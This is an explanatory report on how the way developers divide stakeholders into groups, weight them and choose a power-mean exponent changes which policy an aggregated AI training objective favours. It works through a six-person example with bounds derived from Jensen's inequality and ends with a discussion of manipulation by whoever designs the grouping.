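# Who defines the stakeholder groups an AI system aggregates, and how that choice steers its objective

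## Rewards, groups and the objective that combines them

Developers sometimes have to train one AI system for people who want different things from it. They can sort the people into groups, estimate how well a given behaviour would serve each group, and combine the estimates into a single score, called the objective, which the system is trained to maximise. The result depends on what the people want, the formula that combines the estimates, and how somebody divided the people into groups. Changing the groups can change which behaviour scores highest, even if the people's preferences and the formula stay the same. An objective's stakeholders are the people whose rewards it should take into account.

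### Reward, policy and human feedback

A reward is a number that measures how good a system's behaviour is for somebody. For a language model, the behaviour is usually a response to a prompt. Developers rarely write the rewards by hand and instead train a second network, the reward model, to predict them. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) defines a reward model as a function that assigns a real-valued score to each pair of prompt and response. Where people disagree, it makes more sense to think of each stakeholder as having their own reward, so the same behaviour might be worth 8 to one person and 2 to another.

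A policy determines how the system behaves. In a language model, it sets the probability of each response to every prompt. In other systems, it may allocate a scarce resource. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) describes a health programme in which the policy chooses which beneficiary staff attend to next, on a limited budget. Each policy gives every stakeholder some reward, so developers can compare two policies by comparing their lists of rewards.

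Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a widely used way to train a policy from people's judgments. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, describe three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on responses that people have written. Annotators then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the developers fit a reward model to their choices. They usually assume that the probability of preferring one response to another is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the first response's reward minus the second's, so a difference of 0 gives 50% and a difference of 1 gives about 73%. In the last stage, reinforcement learning trains the policy to produce responses with a high predicted reward, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Without the penalty, the policy can exploit errors in the reward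 model. Lambert (2026), in a textbook also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how the field grew from this recipe into a broader set of techniques. Developers still use people's comparisons. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5 system card* (2026) lists preference selection among the tasks of the company's crowd workers, alongside training towards a written constitution.

### Why one objective for people who disagree

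The standard method pools all annotators' comparisons. Halpern and colleagues point out that this treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared judgment. If the conflicts are real, fitting the reward model amounts to holding a vote. Given unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to give each response any score, the fitted rewards rank responses by their Borda score, the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative. Developers who pool the data adopt something close to this voting rule without having chosen it, whether or not it is a good one.

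*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example of what pooling can lose. Half of a population assigns the alternatives A, B and C rewards of 1, 1/2 and 0, and the other half assigns them 0, 1/2 and 1. All three tie in the pooled comparisons, so a random tie-break may select A or C, which gives half the people a reward of 0. A developer who learns a separate reward for each half and maximizes the reward of the worse-off half selects B, which gives everyone 1/2.

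Another response to disagreement is to give up on a common objective and fit the system to each user. Gârbacea (2026) defends this in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*. If 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like caveats, a model trained on the aggregate suits the 60%. The argument is convincing for tone, length and technical depth. But running a separate model for each user is expensive, and auditors and regulators have a harder time holding a system to account if it behaves differently for everyone. Gârbacea discusses these drawbacks and considers them manageable.

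Gârbacea accepts that behaviour affecting other people, such as spreading misinformation or producing content that harms third parties, has to stay the same for everybody, whatever the individual user prefers. Some decisions also cannot be made separately for each person. In the health programme of Kim and colleagues, giving attention to one beneficiary leaves less for others. When people disagree about shared matters like these, a developer needs some rule for combining what they want.

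Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, built an early system with an explicit rule for combining preferences. Small groups of participants in the United Kingdom wrote their opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model drafted 16 consensus statements, and a reward model predicted how far each participant would agree with each draft. A formula combined those predictions into one score per draft, and the system selected the draft with the highest score. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of ordinary prompted models more than 70% of the time.

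### The power mean

The formula that Bakker and colleagues used belongs to a family called the power means. For positive numbers m_1 to m_n, with weights w_1 to w_n that sum to 1, the power mean is

(w_1 × m_1^p + w_2 × m_2^p + … + w_n × m_n^p)^(1/p).

The numbers are the rewards of individuals or groups, and the parameter p sets how much the low ones count. At p = 1 the formula is the ordinary weighted average. At p = 0 it would divide by zero, but as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, the product of all the m_k^(w_k). At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, 1 divided by the weighted average of the reciprocals. As p approaches −∞, the result approaches the lowest of the numbers, and ranking policies by that lowest number is called maximin.

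An example with six people and two policies shows how p works. Policy X gives persons 1 to 4 a reward of 8 each and persons 5 and 6 a reward of 2 each. Policy Y gives everyone 4.5. There are no groups yet, so each person enters the formula separately with a weight of 1/6. At p = −1, policy X scores 6 / (4 × 1/8 + 2 × 1/2) = 6 / 1.5 = 4. Policy Y scores 4.5 at every p, because the power mean of equal numbers is that number.

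| p | Name | Policy X | Policy Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | average | 6 | 4.5 | X |
| 0 | geometric mean | about 5.04 | 4.5 | X |
| −1 | harmonic mean | 4 | 4.5 | Y |
| towards −∞ | maximin | 2 | 4.5 | Y |

The two policies tie at p = −1/2. Kim and colleagues warn that a small change in p can sometimes lead to a dramatically different policy, as it would here near p = −1/2.

Values of p below 1 penalize inequality. Suppose two people have rewards of 8 and 2, and a new policy changes these to 6 and 4. The average is 5 in both cases, but the geometric mean rises from 4 to about 4.9 and the harmonic mean from 3.2 to 4.8. This happens because a small gain for person k raises the score in proportion to w_k × m_k^(p−1). If the two people have equal weights, a gain counts equally for both at p = 1, where the second factor is always 1. At p = −1 that factor is 1/m_k², so a small gain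 for somebody at 2 counts sixteen times as much as the same gain for somebody at 8.

Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, derives the same family from axioms. These include that raising anyone's reward raises the score, that swapping people's labels doesn't change it, that people unaffected by a choice have no influence on it, and that doubling every reward doubles the score. Only power means satisfy all the axioms. Cousins then adds the Pigou–Dalton transfer principle, under which the score must not fall if the average stays the same and nobody ends up further from it. This rules out every p above 1, but choosing among the remaining values is still a value judgment.

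The formula needs positive rewards. A reward of 0 makes the harmonic mean divide by zero. If one takes the limit instead, the score is 0 whenever a single person's reward is 0, however well everybody else does. With equal weights, rewards of 2 and −2 have no harmonic mean, because their reciprocals sum to zero. Kim and colleagues assume that all rewards lie between two positive bounds. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, use a formula that ranks options as a power mean does, but first add a constant (0.5 in their experiments) to each person's number. Both steps matter, because for p other than 1 the choice of zero point can change the ranking. Cousins makes a related complaint about tasks that come with losses instead of rewards, and sees no clearly neutral way to convert one into the other.

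The rewards must also be comparable between people, so that an 8 for person 1 is better than a 2 for person 5. Bakker and colleagues say they assume this for simplicity, but it is a strong assumption. *PEBS* (2026), a paper on calibrating reward models to individual raters, reports that annotators use the same 0–100 scale differently. Pairwise comparisons do not solve this problem either because, as Liu and colleagues note, they reveal only differences between rewards.

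In the six-person example, suppose persons 5 and 6 actually stand 3 points higher under both policies, at 5 under X and 7.5 under Y. Their choices between X and Y would not change. Yet at p = −1 without groups, X now wins, scoring about 6.7 to Y's 5.2. Under the plain average, the correction adds one point to each policy's score and leaves their ranking the same. A developer who picks p below 1 therefore relies on reward levels that comparisons alone cannot supply. The rest of the example treats the original numbers as true and comparable.

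### Franchise, partition and weights

Some methods put individuals' rewards directly into the formula. For instance, *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) describes a procedure that estimates a reward function for each person and then merges these functions into one. Many other methods work with groups. A partition divides the stakeholders into groups so that each person is in exactly one group. The group reward is the average reward of a group's members under a given policy, and the power mean combines the group rewards.

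Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, train language models on scores from groups, which are countries in one dataset and demographic groups in another. At each step, a central server sends the model's answers to all the groups, each group returns a reward based on a prediction of its members' survey responses, and the server combines the rewards into one number for training. They report that plain averaging neglects the worst-served groups, while training on the lowest group reward reduces overall performance. They propose shifting weight during training towards groups that have done badly so far, which improved the result for the worst-off group by up to 28% over averaging.

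Equal weights count every group the same, whatever its size, while population weights count each group in proportion to its number of members. Suppose a group of 90 people has a group reward of 6 and a group of 10 people has a group reward of 3. At p = 1, population weights give a score of 5.7 and equal weights give 4.5. If the larger group is split into two groups of 45, each still at 6, the score with population weights stays at 5.7. Cousins defends weights on the ground that such a split doesn't change the score. With equal weights the score rises to 5, because the same 90 people now hold two thirds of the total weight instead of half.

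The franchise is the set of people who count at all, however they are grouped or weighted. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) treats selecting annotators and aggregating their judgments as separate design decisions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a reward model trained on labels from an unrepresentative pool of contractors does not lead to a policy that optimises society's preferences. Regrouping the contractors would not help, because the formula includes no rewards for people outside the pool. Bakker and colleagues saw the effect of exclusion on a small scale. When they silently left some participants' opinions out of the drafting, those participants were more likely to dissent from the resulting statement.

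The three choices are easy to confuse because one can have the same effect as another. Giving a group a weight of zero has the same effect as removing its members from the franchise, which Cousins rules out by requiring that every part of the population carry some weight. When groups are weighted equally, splitting a group raises its members' weight, as in the example of the 90 people. But the choices are not always interchangeable. Under maximin, the weights drop out of the formula, as Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024) observe in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*. The partition still matters because it determines which averages are compared to find the lowest.

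### Six people in one group

Suppose policies X and Y are compared again with p = −1, but with all six people in a single group. The group reward is (4 × 8 + 2 × 2) / 6 = 6 under X and 4.5 under Y. The power mean of a single group reward is that reward, so X wins. Without groups, X scored 4 and lost, even though the people, their rewards and p were the same.

The difference is where the averaging happens. A group's reward is the plain average of its members' rewards, which is the rule for p = 1 and does not penalize inequality. The parameter p acts only on differences between groups. Once persons 5 and 6 share a group with everybody else, their 2s are averaged into the group's 6, so no value of p can give them extra weight, and even maximin would choose X.

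Putting everyone in a single group is an extreme case, and other partitions of the six give different scores. Developers can define groups in many ways. Kim and colleagues allow stakeholders to be the demographics of a democracy, the parties with an interest in a company, or different values. Some methods instead find groups by clustering annotators, though *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) cautions that it is sometimes ambiguous who belongs to which group. Zhong and colleagues treat both the parties and their weights as "externally specified", which is reasonable in a proof. In practice, somebody has to specify them, and in the example that person can pick the winner.

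## How far the choice of groups can move the result

Putting all six people in one group changes the winner, but only by removing the division into groups. A developer can cause the same reversal by changing who is grouped with whom, while keeping the number and sizes of the groups fixed.

### Packing and cracking in pairs

Suppose the developer keeps p at −1 and divides the six people into the pairs {1,2}, {3,4} and {5,6}. Under policy X, where persons 5 and 6 have a reward of 2 and the others 8, the group rewards are 8, 8 and 2, and X scores

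3 / (1/8 + 1/8 + 1/2) = 3 / 0.75 = 4.

Policy Y scores 4.5, as always, and wins. Now let persons 4 and 5 trade places. The pairs become {1,2}, {3,5} and {4,6}, the group rewards under X become 8, 5 and 5, and X scores

3 / (1/8 + 1/5 + 1/5) = 3 / 0.525 ≈ 5.71.

X wins. The choice between equal weights and population weights doesn't affect this result, because both give each of the three pairs a weight of one third.

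Keeping persons 5 and 6 together is an example of packing, which means putting people with similar rewards in the same group so that the group's average reflects their position. Separating them is an example of cracking, which means spreading badly-off people across groups of better-off people so that no group's average reflects their position. Both terms come from how voting districts are drawn.

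The choice of pairs can change the winner even under maximin, which depends only on the worst-off group's reward. The lowest group reward under X is 2 with the packed pairs and 5 with the cracked pairs, so X loses to Y's 4.5 in the first case and beats it in the second. The same reversal occurs at every p below −1/2. In that range, X's score with the packed pairs is the same as its score without groups, which is below 4.5, while its score with the cracked pairs is never below 5. Above −1/2, X wins with either pairing. A developer who lowers p below −1/2 out of concern for the worst-off therefore makes the result depend on the pairing.

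Of the fifteen ways to divide six people into three pairs, the three that keep persons 5 and 6 together make Y win, and the other twelve make X win. The permitted group sizes matter too. If every group must have at least three members, perhaps to protect privacy, the most the developer can do for persons 5 and 6 is to group them with one better-off person. Under X, the groups {1,2,3} and {4,5,6} then have rewards of 8 and 4, and X scores 5.33. With this minimum size, Y can't win at p = −1, however the developer assigns people to groups.

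The partition can also decide who gets the low rewards under an unequal policy. Let policy Z give persons 1 and 2 a reward of 2 and everybody else 8. Without groups, X and Z tie at 4, as they should, because they differ only in which two people do badly. With the pairs {1,2}, {3,5} and {4,6}, X scores 5.71 and Z scores 4. With {1,3}, {2,4} and {5,6}, the scores are reversed. Each policy scores higher when the two people it serves badly are in different groups.

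### What a small gain is worth

So far the developer has chosen between finished policies, but the partition also affects training, which adjusts a policy in small steps. With three pairs and p = −1, a small gain for one person raises the score in proportion to 1/m², where m is the average reward of that person's pair. When persons 5 and 6 form a pair, a gain for person 5 counts sixteen times as much as a gain for person 1, the same as without groups. When person 5 is paired with person 3 instead, a gain for person 5 counts only about two and a half times as much as a gain for person 1, and exactly as much as a gain for person 3, although person 5 has a reward of 2 and person 3 has 8.

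Suppose a change to policy X would take 1 from person 5 and give 2 to person 3. With the packed pairs, the score drops from 4 to about 3.32, so training would avoid the change. With the cracked pairs, the average of {3,5} rises from 5 to 5.5 and the score rises from 5.71 to 5.92, so training would make the change, and person 5 would drop from 2 to 1.

This weakens one reason for choosing a p below 1. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) treats each user's reward as a separate entry in the formula. It uses a strict version of the Pigou–Dalton principle, under which a transfer from a better-off user to a worse-off one must raise the score if the transfer is smaller than the gap between them. Every power mean with p below 1 satisfies this principle. When group averages replace the users' rewards, the principle still holds between groups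 but can fail between individual users.

A transfer within a group doesn't change the group's average reward, so it doesn't change the score. But a transfer between groups can lower the score, even when it goes from a better-off person to a worse-off one. For example, the groups {1,2,3,5} and {4,6}, weighted by population, have average rewards of 6.5 and 5 under X, which gives a score of 5.91. If person 4, who has 8 points, gives one to person 5, who has 2, the averages become 6.75 and 4.5. The score falls to 5.79 because person 4 belongs to the group with the lower average.

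Something similar happens with trained classifiers. *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (Speicher, Heidari and colleagues, 2018) used data on incomes and criminal defendants to examine learning methods that aim to equalise outcomes between groups. The methods removed inequality between groups, but that was sometimes only a small fraction of total inequality, and inequality within groups could rise enough to leave the population worse off overall than under ordinary training. These methods reduce gaps, whereas a power mean also rewards raising everyone, so the finding does not carry over directly, but it suggests that the problem is not just an artefact of the invented six-person example.

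Monitoring group rewards would not reveal inequality within the groups. Srewa and colleagues track disparity during training with a Fairness Index, which they compute from the spread of the group rewards around their mean. The index equals 1 when all groups have the same reward. If the groups are {1,2,5} and {3,4,6}, both have a reward of 6 under policy X, so the index would be 1 even though persons 5 and 6 each receive a quarter of what each of the others does.

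### Splitting a group

All the groups in the pairs were the same size. When group sizes differ, the score also depends on how the groups are weighted. If every group has equal weight, a developer can change the score without mixing members of different groups.

Take the groups {1,2,3,4} and {5,6}. Their rewards under X are 8 and 2, so with equal weights X scores 2 / (1/8 + 1/2) = 3.2 and loses. Now split the first group into four groups of one person each. The group rewards are 8, 8, 8, 8 and 2, and X scores

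5 / (4 × 1/8 + 1/2) = 5.

X wins, although every group, before and after the split, contains only people with identical rewards. Splitting the four people into two groups gives X a score of 4, and splitting them into three gives it 4.57, which is enough to win. Splitting groups can also lower X's score. If the developer keeps the four together and separates persons 5 and 6, X scores only 2.67, because people with a reward of 2 now make up two of the three groups.

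In general, if k groups have a reward of 8 and j groups have a reward of 2, X beats Y whenever k/j is above roughly 2.86, regardless of how many people each group contains. Two developers who agree on everybody's rewards, on p and on which people resemble one another could still train towards different policies because one divides people into finer categories.

Population weights remove this effect. With the groups {1,2,3,4} and {5,6}, the weighted sum inside the formula is 4/6 × 1/8 + 2/6 × 1/2 = 1/4, so X scores 4. Splitting the first group replaces the term 4/6 × 1/8 with four terms of 1/6 × 1/8, which add up to the same amount, so X still scores 4.

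Cousins bases a defence of weights on this property and calls such a split a weight-preserving decomposition. The property holds only if the new subgroups have equal rewards. Population weights keep the score stable when the developer labels similar people more or less finely, but not when the developer changes who is grouped with whom, as the two sets of pairs showed.

*Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare* (Wienand, Magdalou and colleagues, 2026) turns the same idea into an axiom. This economics paper divides a population into types, groups of people with the same background circumstances, such as parental income. Its axiom requires that splitting a type into two subgroups with the same income distribution leave social welfare unchanged. For example, if two types with identical distributions make up 50% and 30% of a society, merging them into one type of 80% must make no difference. The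 paper combines this axiom with others about how to rank societies with types of equal size, and with a requirement that copying the whole population several times change nothing. Together these force each type's weight to equal its share of the population. The paper notes that some recent work in the field weights all types equally, which limits that work's usefulness when types differ in size.

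Speicher and colleagues make a related complaint that many measures of group fairness in machine learning ignore group size. In one of their examples, group A contains 70% of the relevant people and group B contains 30%. One classifier wrongly gives a positive label to 80% of group A and 60% of group B, and another wrongly gives one to 60% of group A and 80% of group B. Both classifiers have a 20-point gap between the groups, so they are equally fair by a measure based on that gap. On an index that accounts for group size, the first scores 0.06 and the second scores 0.04.

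Wienand and colleagues also have a reason to want the partition to matter. They compare two societies with identical distributions of income. In one, people's circumstances at birth determine their prospects, and in the other they have no effect. A planner who considers only the list of incomes would rate the societies equally. To rank the first society lower, Wienand and colleagues need a measure that uses groups, so that differences between groups count as unfair in a way that differences within a group do not. A developer could defend averaging within groups on the same ground, but only if the partition follows the circumstances people should not suffer for. The defence would not apply if the developer had paired person 3 with person 5 for some other reason.

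### The bounds under population weights

With population weights and any p up to 1, a policy's score is at least the score from individual-level aggregation, which applies the formula directly to each person's reward, and at most the plain average of those rewards. Neither bound depends on the partition. For policy X at p = −1, the bounds are 4 and 6.

The proof uses Jensen's inequality, which says that if a function is convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards, its value at an average is never more than the average of its values. The function 1/x is convex for positive x. In the group {2,8}, for example, the reciprocal of the average is 1/5 = 0.2, while the average of the reciprocals 1/2 and 1/8 is 0.3125.

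Let N be the number of people and let group k have n_k members with an average reward of m_k. Jensen's inequality, multiplied through by n_k, gives for every group

n_k / m_k ≤ the sum of 1/r_i over the group's members,

where r_i is the reward of person i. Add these inequalities over all groups and divide by N. The left side becomes the sum of w_k / m_k with population weights w_k = n_k / N, and the right side becomes the average of 1/r_i over the whole population. The score is 1 divided by the left side, and the individual-level score is 1 divided by the right side. Taking reciprocals reverses the inequality, so the score is at least as high as the individual-level score.

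The same steps work for other values of p. For any negative p, x^p is convex, and raising both sides to the power 1/p reverses the inequality, as taking the reciprocal did. For p between 0 and 1, x^p is concave, so Jensen's inequality has the opposite direction, and raising both sides to the power 1/p preserves that direction. At p = 0, the logarithm, which is also concave, replaces x^p. At p = 1, the two sides are equal.

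For any p up to 1, the score is at most the weighted average of the group rewards. This upper bound holds because p = 1 gives that average and, as Pardeshi and colleagues prove, a power mean never decreases as p increases. With population weights, the average is everyone's total reward divided by N, however people are grouped. Under X, it is 36/6 = 6.

Merging two groups follows the same logic, with groups in place of people. If groups a and b merge, the new group reward is the average of m_a and m_b, weighted by size. Jensen's inequality then gives

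(n_a + n_b) / m_ab ≤ n_a / m_a + n_b / m_b,

so the merger never lowers the score. It raises the score whenever the two group rewards differ and p is below 1. Splitting is the reverse of merging and therefore never raises the score.

With six groups of one person each, for instance, X scores 4. Merging persons 3 and 5 raises the score to 4.71, which is enough to beat Y, and then merging persons 4 and 6 as well raises it to 5.71. Merging persons 1 and 2 doesn't change the score, because they have the same reward, and neither does merging {3,5} with {4,6}, because both groups have an average of 5. Putting everyone in one group raises the score to 6.

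How far a merger moves the score depends on how much the merged people's rewards differ. Suppose two people have an average reward of m, with one d above it and the other d below. Their harmonic mean is m − d²/m, so replacing it with the plain average adds d²/m. For a given average, this increase grows with the square of d. It is 9/5, or 1.8, for people at 8 and 2, but only about 0.03 for people at 8 and 7.

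An empirical result from Wienand and colleagues fits this pattern. They ranked American birth cohorts from the 1940s to the 1980s by a measure that combines the average prospects of people with different parental incomes. The ranking was the same whether they sorted people into five bands of parental income or treated each income level as its own type. Each band groups people with similar parental incomes, who have similar prospects in their model, so the result does not show that the ranking would stay the same if groups mixed rich and poor.

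Measures of inequality offer another way to express the bounds. Speicher and colleagues use the generalized entropy indices, a family of measures that separate total inequality into a part between groups and a part within them. *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* (2026), which applies these indices to the exposure that providers receive, describes the between-group part as the unfairness that would remain if every member of a group received the group's average. An objective built on group averages penalises only this part. For p = −1 and population weights the link is exact, if one uses the index of order −1:

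score = average reward / (1 + 2 × between-group inequality).

Under X, between-group inequality is 0.25 and the score is 6/1.5 = 4, both with six groups of one person and with the packed pairs. With the cracked pairs, between-group inequality falls to 0.025 and the score rises to 6/1.05, or about 5.71. Swapping two people between groups has moved nine tenths of the measured inequality inside the groups, where the objective doesn't penalise it. Speicher and colleagues prove another form of the rule about splitting: dividing groups further, say by race and gender instead of race alone, never reduces between-group inequality, which equals total inequality once everybody has their own group.

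Auditors and developers can check whether the partition could change the ranking by calculating each policy's bounds, which are its individual-level score and its plain average. If one policy's whole range lies above another's, no partition can reverse their order under population weights. A version of Y that gave everyone 3.9 would lose to X under any partition, and one that gave everyone 6.1 would always win. Y's actual score of 4.5 falls inside X's range of 4 to 6, so the partition can decide which policy wins. A developer who has only group averages cannot run this check, because it requires individual rewards.

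### Equal weights and the bounds

Equal weights can take the score outside the range in both directions. The groups {1,2,3,4}, {5} and {6} gave X a score of 2.67, well below 4. With {1}, {2}, {3} and {4,5,6}, the group rewards are 8, 8, 8 and 4, and X scores

4 / (3 × 1/8 + 1/4) = 6.4,

which is more than the average reward of the six people. The highest score available is about 6.67, from the groups {1}, {2} and {3,4,5,6}.

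Equal group weights widen the range because they change how much each person counts, as well as averaging away the differences inside each group as any group rule does. A person alone in one of four groups has a quarter of the total weight, while a person who shares a group with two others has a twelfth. In the partition that scores 6.4, persons 1, 2 and 3 together hold three quarters of the weight. The proof above still holds if the average and the individual-level score are both calculated with these personal weights. The score of 6.4 lies between the weighted individual-level score of 5.33 and the weighted average of 7, but both bounds now depend on the partition.

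The following scores for policy X all use p = −1. Policy Y scores 4.5 throughout.

| Groups | Group rewards under X | Population weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| six groups of one | 8, 8, 8, 8, 2, 2 | 4 | 4 |
| {1,2}, {3,4}, {5,6} | 8, 8, 2 | 4 | 4 |
| {1,2,3,4}, {5,6} | 8, 2 | 4 | 3.2 |
| {1}, {2}, {3}, {4}, {5,6} | 8, 8, 8, 8, 2 | 4 | 5 |
| {1,2,3,4}, {5}, {6} | 8, 2, 2 | 4 | 2.67 |
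| {1}, {2}, {3}, {4,5,6} | 8, 8, 8, 4 | 5.33 | 6.4 |
| {1,2}, {3,5}, {4,6} | 8, 5, 5 | 5.71 | 5.71 |
| one group of six | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Six people can be divided into groups in 203 ways. With population weights, Y wins in 30 of them, exactly those in which neither person 5 nor person 6 shares a group with anyone better off. A single group that mixes either of them with someone better off is therefore enough for X to win. With equal weights, Y wins in 89, but this does not make equal weights safer for the badly off, because X can win under them even when no group mixes people with different rewards.

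With population weights, the direction of the effect is at least predictable. Whoever draws the groups can raise an unequal policy's score but cannot push it below the individual-level score, so in a comparison with a policy that treats everyone alike, such as Y, the choice of groups can only help the unequal policy. With equal weights, the choice of groups can favor either policy.

### When the partition makes no difference

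The choice of groups doesn't affect the score if p = 1 and the developer uses population weights, because the score is then the plain average of everyone's rewards. But this objective gives no priority to the worse-off. Population weights are necessary for this result. With p = 1 and equal weights, X scores 5 for the groups {1,2,3,4} and {5,6}, 6.8 if the first group splits into individuals, and 4 if the second one does. In the last case X loses to Y, so with equal weights the choice of groups can change the winner even at p = 1.

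The partition also makes no difference, again with population weights, if all members of each group have the same reward. The score then equals the individual-level score, as in the five table rows with a score of 4. But this condition can hold under one policy and fail under another. Persons 1 and 2 have equal rewards under X, Y and Z, but could have very different rewards under another policy that arises in training. For the partition to be harmless during training, the members of each group would need equal rewards under every policy being considered, so it isn't enough for a developer to check the current model.

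A policy that treats everyone alike gets the same score under every partition, every p and both weighting rules, so Y stays at 4.5 throughout. The partition can therefore affect a comparison only by changing the scores of policies that treat people differently.

The remaining way to remove the effect is to change the definition of the group reward. The partition matters because the method uses one kind of average inside the groups and another between them. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), a mathematical book on measuring biological diversity, uses a chain rule for power means, which says that the mean of a whole population equals the size-weighted mean of the group means, as long as both steps use the same exponent p. The book applies the rule to a set of islands that have no species in common, and shows that the diversity of the whole set depends only on the diversity and relative size of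 each island.

In the example, this means using the harmonic mean of each pair's individual rewards as its group reward. The pair {3,5} then has a group reward of 2 / (1/8 + 1/2) = 3.2 instead of 5. With the cracked pairs, the group rewards are 8, 3.2 and 3.2, and the score is 3 / (1/8 + 1/3.2 + 1/3.2) = 4, the same as with the packed pairs, because the calculation now amounts to aggregating over individuals.

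*N-ary quasi-arithmetic means and families without regularity* (2026) starts from the same property and derives the rules that have it. It states the property as a replacement axiom, which says that replacing the values in any block with copies of the block's mean leaves the overall mean unchanged. Given symmetry and strict monotonicity, the only rules that satisfy the axiom are those that transform each value, take a plain average and reverse the transformation. Power means have this form. A rule that takes plain averages within groups and a harmonic mean between them violates this axiom, because replacing 8 and 2 with two copies of their plain average, 5, changes their harmonic mean from 3.2 to 5.

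A developer can average too early over episodes as well as over people. Fan and colleagues describe a policy that gives one of two users a reward of 1 and the other 0, choosing at random in each episode. Each user expects 0.5, so the geometric mean of the expected rewards is 0.5. But one user gets 0 in every episode, so the geometric mean of the actual rewards is always 0. Fan and colleagues therefore apply the formula to each episode first and then average the results. Jensen's inequality guarantees that this never gives a higher score than averaging first, and it is also why individual-level aggregation never scores above a partition with population weights.

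Group weights have no effect on maximin, which depends only on the lowest group reward. Splitting a group whose members all have the same reward just repeats that reward, so the minimum doesn't change. Mixing people with different rewards in one group can still change it, as in the pairs, where it moved from 2 to 5.

The table below shows how each move changes the score of a fixed policy. The first two rows assume p is below 1. Regrouping means moving people between existing groups without changing group sizes.

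| Weighting rule | Split a group | Merge groups | Regroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population weights | falls or stays the same; no change if the new groups have equal rewards | rises or stays the same | rises or falls, between the individual-level score and the average |
| Equal weights | rises or falls, even if the group is uniform | rises or falls | rises or falls, and can leave that range if group sizes differ |
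| Maximin, with either rule | falls or stays the same; no change if the group is uniform | rises or stays the same | rises or falls, between the lowest individual reward and the average |

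## When drawing the groups becomes manipulation

A developer who knows these effects can use them to make a preferred policy win, but even one who has never thought about them must put person 5 in some group, and that choice can also decide the winner. Anyone who builds an objective from group rewards influences the result, so influence alone doesn't make a choice of groups an abuse.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues, 2026) treats aligning a system that affects several people as a problem of social choice, the study of how to combine individual preferences into one decision. Researchers in that field usually reserve the word "manipulation" for tactical voting, in which voters misreport their preferences to get a better result. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) finds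 this too narrow because it leaves out the people who design the procedure.

### Baum's taxonomy

Baum splits the design of any such procedure into three decisions: whose values count (standing, which this report calls the franchise), how to find out each person's values (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). Someone can interfere with these decisions while designing the rules, or later, when the system applies the rules to real people. The table gives Baum's examples. The last column adds a way to make policy X win in the six-person example at p = −1, where X loses to Y by 4 to 4.5 without groups or interference.

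| Decision | Design | Implementation | Six-person example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | give standing only to allies | kill rivals | leave out persons 5 and 6: X scores 8, Y 4.5 |
| Measurement | ask loaded questions | forcibly assimilate rivals | record persons 5 and 6 three points too high: X scores 6.67, Y 5.19 |
| Aggregation | gerrymander | none | pair persons 5 and 6 with persons 3 and 4: X scores 5.71, Y 4.5 |

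One cell has no example because Baum counts every change in how values are combined, even one made by a hacker, as a change to the design. That classification works less well for a system that sorts users into groups by their behaviour while it runs. A user who starts answering differently can move to another group and change both groups' averages without anyone changing the system's rules.

Baum defines manipulation in two slightly different ways. In the introduction, it is any action that changes society's combined values so that the result suits the actor better. Later, it is any action that can alter a social choice process, whoever benefits. A developer who adopts a grouping without checking its effects, and then dislikes the result, has manipulated only in the second sense. Manipulation isn't always wrong under either definition. Teaching ethics, for example, changes people's values,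 and Baum wants more of it. Definitions this broad are useful for listing what can go wrong, but they don't distinguish abuse from legitimate choices.

One abuse on Baum's list is to "select an ethically defensible option for an ethically indefensible reason". Several ways of settling standing, measurement and aggregation are ethically defensible, and designers can compare them and adopt the one most likely to produce the result they want. This abuse cannot be detected from the finished design.

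This gives a developer more power when there are more defensible options. Suppose a developer who wants Y to win can pair the six people by department, age, site, shift or job grade. Only three of the fifteen possible pairings make Y win, so a random pairing does so one time in five. If the five criteria produce independent random pairings, the chance that at least one makes Y win is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. With ten criteria it is about 89%. A developer who wants X to win hardly needs to search, because the first pairing works four times in five. In each case the developer can give a respectable, and possibly true, reason for the criterion.

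### Whether any grouping is neutral

One argument, if it works, casts suspicion on every group-based objective, however honest the developer:

1. The winning policy depends on the partition.
2. No partition is neutral.
3. So whoever draws the partition has an influence on the result that does not come from the people whose rewards it combines.

Baum (2020) argues in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* that society has no single aggregate view for an AI system to discover, because the result depends on decisions about whose views to include, how to measure them and how to combine them.

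The first premise is true of only some comparisons, as the bounds under population weights showed. If no partition changes the winner of a comparison, drawing the groups gives nobody power over it.

The obvious challenge to the second premise is to drop the groups and aggregate individuals. The usual way to make "neutral" precise is a condition called anonymity. In voting, it means that the result stays the same if two voters swap their ballots (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024, *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*). Most partitions fail the equivalent test for rewards. Take the pairs {1,2}, {3,4} and {5,6} under policy X, and let persons 4 and 5 swap rewards, so that person 4 has 2 and person 5 has 8. The six rewards are the same, but the score rises from 4 to 5.71. Individual-level aggregation passes the test because it ignores who has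 which reward.

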